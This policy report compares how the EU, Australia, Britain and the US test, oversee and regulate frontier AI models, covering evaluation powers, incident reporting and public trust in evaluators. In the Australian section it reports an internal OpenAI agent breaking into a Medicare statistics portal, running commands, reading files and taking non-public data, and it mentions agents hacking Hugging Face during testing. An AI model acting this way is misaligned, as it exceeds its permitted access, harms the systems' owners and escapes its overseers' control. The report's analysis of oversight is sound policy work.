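
Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

Officials normally start with an information request under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer has answered every question. Before any evaluation, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

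A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement* (2026). The panel can't order an evaluation, and the AI Office doesn't have to wait for an alert.

To evaluate a model, the Commission can request its source code and access to it through a software interface or other technical means. The request must give reasons and set a deadline. The Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation if they have the right skills and are independent of AI developers. The Act does not specify whether a developer must supply a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, which evaluators often need. The wording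 seems broad enough to include one, but a developer could contest that.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum often mentioned in press reports applies to banned uses of AI. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn.

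However, developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so an evaluation may begin only after customers are using it.

### What the Code of Practice says about outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk, including by attacking them as an adversary would, but does not require developers to use outside testers. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025, goes further. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

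Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, alongside their own tests. The Code makes two exceptions:

- **The model is similarly safe.** A developer can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable earlier model.
- **No evaluator is available.** A developer can proceed if it searched early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

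The exception for similar models avoids repeating a full evaluation after every small update. But the developer decides whether the models are similar, and it may miss a new capability that an outside evaluator might find. The exception for a lack of evaluators could matter more, since few organisations can test frontier models and developers release new ones often. It prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also gives developers less reason to help train more of them.

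The Code also asks signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with few safeguards. Signatories are also asked not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings, which is a form of the safe harbour researchers have asked for. Developers still choose their evaluators, so the Code does little to stop them from picking lenient ones.

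### The information requests of August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with regulators, described the AI Office's approach during that year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

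Mätzler writes that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but that may be the day the Commission publicly confirmed them. Zhang (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed them publicly on 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the AI Office. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Some press reports combine the two and suggest that the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies about safety. The number of companies it asked about external evaluations is not public and is probably much smaller.

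It is also unclear whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq calls information requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the Act's rules for AI systems don't require companies to answer a simple request, but companies that do answer can be fined for misleading officials. If the same applies to models, the AI Office began with its mildest option.

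Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the hacking incidents their models caused in the summer before those incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days before the enforcement powers began, the officials had not decided whether to follow up formally. The AI Office later judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent its requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

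This is a modest but real use of legal power. The AI Office could begin a process that can lead to a compulsory evaluation, while AISI could only have asked the companies again. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not accused any company of breaking the rules.

### Does the Act cover models before release?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang argues that because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, the duties to assess risks and report serious incidents may not have applied to the model behind them.

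Virkkunen, by contrast, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That reading fits the purpose of the law better, since developers cannot manage the risks of a finished model without managing how they train and test it. It is also easier to defend when the developer later sells the model, because the Commission can treat the earlier testing as part of the product's history. The Commission's case is weakest for a model that the developer uses only internally, though such a model can still break into other organisations' computers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

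It can also be unclear whether a model with a restricted release is on the EU market. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it could argue that this version was not. The Commission could reply that Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells around the world, is the same model with stronger safeguards. A court may eventually have to decide, but both versions would probably be out of date by then.

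### Can the EU carry out the tests?

The EU has stronger legal powers than Britain but has shown much less skill at testing. Britain's AISI has published detailed results on several frontier models. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has recently appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office can also draw on the scientific panel and on METR, which it has under contract.

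Hiring outsiders makes sense because METR already has tools and experience that would take the AI Office years to build. But METR also works with the developers the Commission regulates and uses free tokens from them, so a company facing an unwelcome finding might dispute whether METR is independent enough to act for the Commission. Requiring stricter independence would shrink an already small pool of experts.

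The EU has also been slow to get access to models. The AI Office was not among the first testers of Mythos Preview in April, and the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for Mythos 5. These cases show how little access the EU could obtain by asking. They are not a fair test of Article 92, because the Commission could not yet enforce it in April and the agency does not have the Commission's powers.

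Even with access to a model's source code, a team conducting a compulsory evaluation might learn little if its tests were not as good as AISI's. The Commission's powers could still be valuable if the threat of an evaluation made developers answer its questions fully, but that threat will weaken if developers come to doubt that the AI Office could carry one out.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

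The Australian government had a more basic problem, because it did not know that anything had happened. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

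The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, created a small test file, and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or login details.

The government's AI and cyber officials learned of the breach about 92 days later, after three separate delays.

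| Period in 2026 | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had the warning but had not passed it on |

OpenAI sent its warning to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily inbox check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the warning nine days after the email arrived.

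A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the delay between OpenAI discovering the breach and sending its email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Without that review, Australia might never have known about the breach. A developer can report only the incidents it notices, so incident reporting depends on monitoring. Outside evaluators can test that monitoring, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

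The breach also fits advice that the Australian government had given its own agencies. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the government told them they did not need the most advanced AI models for protection and should fix long-neglected security basics. A portal that accepts commands from strangers has a basic security flaw. But better basic security would not have helped ministers find out which company's agent was attacking their websites, or why.

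### What OpenAI told parliament

A parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who began with an apology. Kwon said the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". Asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers directly, he said staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for their technical counterparts.

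Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. The company had reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, and OpenAI knew at the time that Australian politicians were watching.

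Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. Because Anthropic searched its own records, an independent evaluator could make the claim more credible by checking a sample of the transcripts and the search method.

OpenAI also supported compulsory incident reporting, which Kwon said would set "clear expectations". A company that already intends to report loses little from such a law, and gains if its competitors have to report too.

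### The role of Australia's AI Safety Institute

In late 2025, Australia announced an AI Safety Institute that would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support action on risks, according to Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. It would also be a central hub for government action on AI, and the government expected it to start work in early 2026, according to InvestorDaily's *Government launches national institute to oversee AI safety*.

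The institute was among the last to learn of the Medicare breach. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had told it, so it did not investigate the agent at the time. It later joined the rapid review that the prime minister's department (PM&C) began on 24 September with the country's cyber agencies and Services Australia. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review was to consider reporting duties, how agencies share information, and whether existing laws deter such incidents.

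The government now wants the institute to assess the safety of frontier models independently, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This is much harder than coordinating other agencies. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the plan, "Where are those people?" The institute could borrow methods from AISI, with which it has an agreement, but it would still need its own staff to run tests and judge the results.

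### From abandoned guardrails to a regulator

Australia's AI policy has changed direction twice in a year. In December 2025 the government shelved a plan for ten mandatory AI guardrails, as businesses had wanted, according to Johnson (2025) in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. In July 2026 it announced national AI standards that would build on its expectations for data centres (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*). A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, with legislation due in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, told SBS that the office would have no statutory powers.

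The government did not yet know about the Medicare breach when it decided to legislate in July. The breach probably explains much of what ministers added on 10 November, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". The same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review.

Under the plan, frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly notify the government of incidents. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), they would also have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and publish their safety frameworks. The regulator would enforce these duties, and the institute would supply technical expertise. *Guardrails for Growth*,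 a British committee report, calls for a similar division of work between AISI and a new regulator.

These are still proposals. The law firm Piper Alderman points out that the government has not said which models the rules would cover or when they would start. The announcement also did not limit how officials could use what a company tells them in an incident report. Without such a limit, a company that fears prosecution may report as little as the law allows. The review did recommend exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses.

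The government is also considering a crime of "failure to prevent", for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that the review recommended this along with criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Under a failure-to-prevent offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that a company intended its agent to break the law, but courts would need to know what counts as reasonable steps, which independent evaluators could help define.

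OpenAI seems unlikely to face charges. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That doesn't settle whether the breach was legal. Outsiders can't check how the review assessed the existing law because the government has not published it in full, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons.

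### What each government could demand and what it received

A government's legal powers have so far been a poor guide to how much developers tell it.

| Government | What it could demand from developers | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Information and, since August 2026, enforceable access to models covered by the AI Act | Early notice of two companies' incidents, replies to its requests, and Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency after months of talks |
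| Australia | No independent evaluation or incident reports under a dedicated AI law | An email 83 days after the breach, then evidence at a hearing |
| UK | No access to unreleased models | Early access to several models, but not to Mythos 5.1 at its release |
| US | No general right to test models before release, though it can restrict exports | Voluntary access for CAISI, including to unreleased models |

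Britain received more useful access than the EU despite weaker legal powers, mainly because developers valued AISI's tests. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, which could not enforce its rules until August. A better test will come when a developer next restricts a powerful model to American customers and the Commission must decide whether to demand access.

The law may also have helped the EU by encouraging OpenAI to tell the Commission about the Hugging Face attack. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, but OpenAI knew it would gain that power within days. When OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach in August, the Australian government had only announced plans to legislate in early 2027, and it didn't receive an email about the breach for another four weeks. Two cases can't prove that the law made the difference, especially since the Hugging Face attack was much larger.

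## Does distrust of experts explain why governments ignore evaluators?

Distrust of experts explains only a small part of how governments treat AI evaluators. Most people in most countries trust scientists, and most Americans want independent experts to test AI, so a government that sidelines evaluators isn't following public opinion. Suspicion of people with ties to AI companies has probably reduced evaluators' influence somewhat in the United States. But it doesn't explain why Britain has no law requiring developers to act on AISI's findings, since British ministers praise AISI.

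"Ignore" is also too strong for much of what governments have done. Britain is raising AISI's budget, and the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports but let it keep testing models. Both governments wanted the information but were reluctant to require developers to act on it.

### Four kinds of distrust

People use "distrust of experts" for at least four attitudes. The broadest is doubt about scientists in general. The best argument for it is that scientists make mistakes, defend their own theories and mix facts with political preferences in ways the public can't easily separate. Judging by its actions, the Trump administration comes closest to this view. Fortune (2026) reported that departures and dismissals had greatly reduced the number of government statisticians, that the administration was at odds with medical organisations over vaccination, and that the Environmental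 Protection Agency had rescinded a scientific finding. These actions could have had separate motives, so they are only weak evidence of a general doubt about scientists.

A narrower suspicion is that AI safety researchers share an ideology or a set of funders. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may look hardest for signs of one, and donors who agree with them will fund more of the same work. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation is exposed to "industry and ideological capture". They call for more independent evaluation by a wider range of people, so that it isn't left to one "ideological camp". David Sacks made a related charge when he questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

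Other critics distrust experts who come from the companies. These experts may own shares, hope to return to the industry or like their former colleagues. Even their warnings can help a developer, because calling a model dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. Gyges objected to METR partly because its staff have friends at AI companies, and the White House reportedly removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

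Finally, someone can trust an evaluator completely and still refuse to let unelected specialists decide what risk is acceptable. An evaluator can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but whether the model's benefits justify that danger is a value judgment, and the people who bear the risk should be able to vote out whoever makes it. Kalkar and colleagues take this position, calling evaluators' findings "evidence, not verdicts" and arguing that lawmakers should decide which risks need regulation. *Guardrails for Growth*, a report by British MPs, also calls for ministers to set the acceptable level of risk.

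These attitudes should lead to different policies. A government that doubted all scientists would have little reason to pay for a testing institute. One that feared a shared ideology could fund evaluators with other outlooks, and one that feared company ties could screen evaluators' staff. A government that objected only to experts making the decisions would keep its evaluators and leave the decisions to ministers, which is close to what Britain does and what Australia plans. The United States has also kept its evaluators, but it appears to have screened at least one for company ties.

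### Do voters distrust scientists?

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) found that in most of these countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to be more involved in society and policymaking. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the United States, Britain and Australia all scored higher. The survey covered 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023, according to *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which describes the data. It therefore predates Trump's second term and the hacking incidents of 2026.

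Trust in scientists may not extend to AI safety evaluators. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* argues that earlier research wrongly treated all scientific occupations as alike. In the United States, an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed on how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

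Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) asked more directly about AI. It surveyed 2,036 Americans in August and September 2025 on how much they trusted various groups to ensure that AI "is developed with proper guardrails". The table shows the share who had a lot of trust or some trust in each group.

| Group | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
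| Independent experts | 56% | 56% | 59% | 48% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 55% | 50% | 41% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

Republicans trusted independent experts about as much as Democrats did, so a Republican administration can't claim that its voters reject them. But Republicans trusted technology companies almost as much as they trusted experts, so an administration that relies on companies to police themselves is closer to the views of its own supporters than to those of the rest of the country. Support for experts was also lukewarm, with only 22% of all respondents trusting them "a lot".

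Fathom has an interest in these results because it promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* describes as a key part of its work. Fathom takes no money from corporations, but it wants governments to authorise independent experts, so it benefits from showing that people trust them. Its question also described the experts as "including those from groups representing the public interest". That phrase sounds reassuring, but it probably made little difference, because 54% trusted "independent organizations" without it.

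Fathom's finding that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs deserves more caution, because few people can have known much about IVOs and their answers probably depended heavily on how Fathom described them. In a later Fathom poll, *AI Governance*, trust in independent experts rose to 71%. Trust in technology companies and federal agencies also rose, to 61% and 51%, so a loss of faith in those institutions does not explain the increased trust in experts.

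Quinnipiac, a university with no IVO programme to promote, found even wider support for outside checks a year later. In its poll, 86% said developers should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% said they should not. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. It followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure. The question was also about standards, which a government could write itself, so the 86% does not measure trust in METR or any other evaluator. Gallup came closer to measuring that trust when it found that 72% of Americans thought independent experts should carry out safety tests.

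### How governments differ from their voters

American policy has been much more permissive than American opinion. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, but its result is consistent with those of pollsters with less interest in the outcome. In Britain too, most people YouGov surveyed wanted an AI regulator, but the government did not create one.

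Voters agree less about who should regulate AI. Gallup found that 54% of Americans wanted the government to write the rules for AI companies and 53% wanted the companies to write a shared set, so some must have chosen both. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but Balara (2025) reported little agreement on who should regulate it. A politician who supports independent tests, as most voters do, can therefore still find no clear majority for any particular regulator.

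Politicians can also safely defy a large majority if few people base their vote on the issue. The evidence from the November 2026 elections is mixed. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and favours strict AI rules, judged that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason people voted against Trump's party. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their noise, so some of those voters may never have thought about safety tests.

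### Do officials use evidence when they have it?

A large experiment in Brazil suggests that many politicians, like voters, trust research evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one part of the study, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of research on whether policies worked. They changed their beliefs when they saw the results, and they valued studies with larger samples more highly. They did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

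In another part of the study, the researchers invited mayors to a session at the annual convention of Brazil's municipalities. The session presented evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and officials left with a printed summary. Informing mayors this way raised the chance that their municipality would send such letters by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33% increase among officials who attended, measured 15 to 24 months later. Those figures imply that about 30% of municipalities would have sent the letters anyway and about 40% did so after the session.

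That is a large effect for one meeting, though most municipalities still did not send the letters. Tax reminders are unusually easy to adopt because they cost little, bring in revenue for the mayor who sends them and have no powerful opponents. Delaying a frontier model would anger its developer, might cost a country investment and, if it worked, would bring benefits that nobody could see. The experiment is good evidence that politicians don't reject expert findings by instinct, but it doesn't show that they would act on a finding that made them enemies.

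The British response to AISI's tests of Mythos Preview fits this pattern. The ministers' letter to businesses required almost nothing from the government, whereas imposing new duties on Anthropic would have been contentious.

An American experiment gives more reason for pessimism. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) described fictional scientists with impressive academic credentials to 1,500 adults. They randomly varied whether each scientist thought the risk from climate change, nuclear waste or allowing people to carry concealed handguns was high or low. Participants then said whether the scientist was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

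Their answers depended on whether his conclusion suited their values. When he warned about climate change, people with egalitarian and communal values were over 60 percentage points more likely to call him an expert than people with hierarchical and individualist values. Both groups saw the same credentials. People who say they respect experts may therefore mean only the experts who agree with them.

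Officials could treat evaluators the same way. A government that expects its own country's AI to be the best might welcome a report that a Chinese model is weak and doubt the same team's report on an American one. CAISI did keep publishing on Chinese models after its other reports stopped, but the officials' stated security concerns could also explain that. Outsiders can't check whether officials accepted CAISI's reassuring findings about American models and rejected its alarming ones, which would settle the question, because those findings are secret.

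Kahan and his colleagues also studied members of the public, on subjects that had divided Americans for years. AI has not yet divided them in the same way. Andy Burnham came to treat the risks of AI as urgent within a few months of taking office, which is easier for a politician when no party has made the subject part of its identity. If AI safety became a cause of one American party, evaluators could lose the other party's trust even if their work stayed the same.

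### Why both institutes dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Britain did so first, in February, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

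In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI. He complained that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", and said the new centre would promote American innovation. His complaint suggests the second kind of distrust, because he associated the old institute's mission with a political agenda. It is weak evidence that he doubted the staff's technical skill, since his department kept the tests and the administration later asked Congress for a larger CAISI budget.

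The British change looks more like a choice of subjects and language. The word "security" is easier to defend to a government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth, and it was more acceptable to Vance's government. AISI continued to study whether people could lose control of AI, which many researchers would call a safety problem, and in 2026 its directors warned Burnham about that risk.

Neither government was following its voters when it turned away from bias and misinformation. In Fathom's 2025 poll, 78% of Americans supported guardrails against misinformation, and 67% supported national security measures. Renaming the institutes brought them closer to officials' priorities but further from some of the harms that worry the public.

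### What Trump objects to

In September 2026 Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). This is an extreme version of the view that elected leaders should decide what risk to accept. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers hear the evidence and then set rules for other bodies to apply. Trump's version leaves the decision to one person and gives evaluators no defined role.

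When he attacked global AI rules as a "globalist scheme", he was objecting to other countries having a say over American companies. He could object to that and still believe everything AISI had published. Business Standard reported that he also dismissed warnings from leading AI figures that unchecked models could threaten humanity. That is closer to distrust of expert judgement, though experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

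Trump's actions show more respect for technical expertise than his language does. His June order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the White House wanted American officials to examine new models before Britain's evaluators did. The administration would not have competed to go first if it thought testing was worthless. It evidently preferred experts who worked in secret and answered to the president.

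### Do evaluators share one outlook?

The charge that evaluators think alike has some merit. Kalkar and colleagues point out that American laws and bills on independent verification mostly concern frontier companies and catastrophic risks. A model that screens job applicants might treat thousands of people unfairly, and a team that looks only for bioweapons and rogue agents would miss that. Public priorities differ too. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

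A shared outlook is also harder to manage than a financial conflict. An evaluator can sell its shares or stay out of a case that involves a friend, but it can't easily set aside its beliefs about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good remedy and call for more research. They are not neutral themselves, because two of them organise a project that tests how AI performs in everyday use, the kind of evaluation they think governments neglect.

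Adan and colleagues find a similar imbalance between countries. Joint tests involve mostly rich countries, and the countries that lead them decide which harms to study and how to score the results. Kenya, for example, did not lead any part of the 2025 exercise or set the scoring. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm and decide how to measure it.

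Supporters of outside evaluation reply that it brings in more viewpoints than leaving the tests to developers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* argues that third parties offer "diverse perspectives and expertise" that better reflect how people use AI. This is convincing for publicly available products, which universities, journalists and campaigners can all test, but less so for unreleased frontier models, which only a handful of organisations get to see. Many of those organisations recruit from the same small pool of people and rely on similar donors.

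A better reply is that evaluators' shared outlook affects which questions they ask more than what they find. Whether Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack did not depend on the testers' beliefs about the future of humanity. METR, which worries about loss of control, criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research without claiming that the risk was high. Judgement matters more when evaluators turn results into forecasts, so AISI's warning about self-improving AI deserves more scrutiny on these grounds than its counts of completed attacks.

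The charge therefore supports funding evaluators with different interests and letting more people choose what evaluators test, but it gives a government little reason to disregard a result that another team could repeat.

### Other explanations for government inaction

Distrust competes with at least five other explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What does not fit |
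|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of experts | Governments cut evaluators' budgets and stop using them | Burns's removal | AISI's growing budget and CAISI's continued tests |
| Competition with China | Governments spare their own developers and hold back China's | CAISI's reports on Chinese models | American approval of chip sales to China |
| Company lobbying | Governments avoid what powerful companies oppose | The same chip approvals | The June ban that took Anthropic's models offline |
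| Secrecy | Governments use findings but hide them | The NSA's classified tests | Britain publishes many findings but has no binding law |
| Budget rules | Evaluators stay poor even when politicians support them | The House ceiling on CAISI's funding | The order to stop CAISI's reports |
| Scientific uncertainty | Governments act on proven harm and hesitate over forecasts | Australia's response to the Medicare breach | The order to stop CAISI's reports |

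Trump, Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz have all argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). They may sincerely believe this, but they can't say that voters want them to put that lead ahead of safety. Swartz's polling company, Change Research, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

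The administration's chip policy also weakens the argument about China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped yet. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of China would have been reluctant to approve so many.

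The chip decision is good evidence that lobbying can change AI policy, but not that it silenced any evaluator. Many Americans suspect that companies have too much influence. In a December 2025 poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 49% said that Big Tech benefited most when the president made AI policy, and 7% said ordinary consumers did. The sponsor campaigns against large technology companies, and a poll can only measure suspicion. Developers also disagree about regulation, and OpenAI told Australia's parliament that it supported mandatory incident reporting. Lobbying is more likely to explain the content of a particular rule than the general lack of rules.

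Secrecy explains CAISI's silence better than distrust does. Officials kept the tests and limited who could read the results. If they had doubted the results, they could have ended the tests and saved the money. Budget rules help explain why CAISI has so little money even though members of both parties want it to have more. Neither explanation applies to Britain, where AISI has a large budget and considerable freedom to publish.

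Scientific uncertainty is the explanation that best fits the British and Australian cases. Australia promised a regulator with penalties after an AI agent had broken into a government website. Burnham ordered reviews of departments' defences after an attack on one department, but answered AISI's forecast about self-improving AI mainly with principles and plans for negotiation. Both governments acted more firmly on damage that had already happened. Officials may also have noticed that some of the evidence is weak. Mythos Preview's most widely cited result came from ten attempts, and the Brazilian mayors showed that politicians can distinguish large studies from small ones.

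Uncertainty is still a weak excuse for failing to collect better evidence. A government that doesn't know how dangerous a model is has more reason to demand access, pay for repeated tests and publish the results than one that already knows. It can do all this before it decides how much risk to accept. Britain and the United States still rely on developers' permission. The reason is probably less doubt about the people who run the tests than the political damage that could come from confronting the developers and, in Britain's case, Washington.

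## Can a law make independent evaluation compulsory?

A law can make independent evaluation compulsory, and Illinois has passed one. From 2028, the largest frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether a developer follows its own safety plan and the law's disclosure rules, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. A bad audit can bring publicity and a fine, but the law doesn't let anyone stop a model because of it. California and Connecticut will approve evaluators without requiring companies to use them, and Congress has not passed any of the stricter federal proposals.

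### How the American measures compare

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the audit law on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to add a compulsory audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The table's Illinois and California rows are based on the text of the enacted laws. The other rows are based on published summaries, and a dash marks a point those summaries leave open.

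| Measure | Who must undergo evaluation | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Guaranteed access | What the public sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above a computing threshold | The developer | The developer | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | A possible fine, but no power to stop the model |
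| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Nobody | The company that wants an audit | Usually that company | None | Details of registered auditors, but not necessarily their findings | No penalty for the audited company under these laws |
| Connecticut pilot (law) | Nobody | The state approves up to five bodies | — | — | — | — |
| Great American AI Act (draft) and FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Developers of frontier models; only very large ones under the FRONTIER AI Act | —, but the federal government would license the candidates | — | — | — | — |
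| American AI Security Act (bill) | Developers of "covered" models | The bill names the National Security Agency (NSA) | — | The model and information on its training, tests and planned release | — | Release generally waits until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. The company and its affiliates must also have earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

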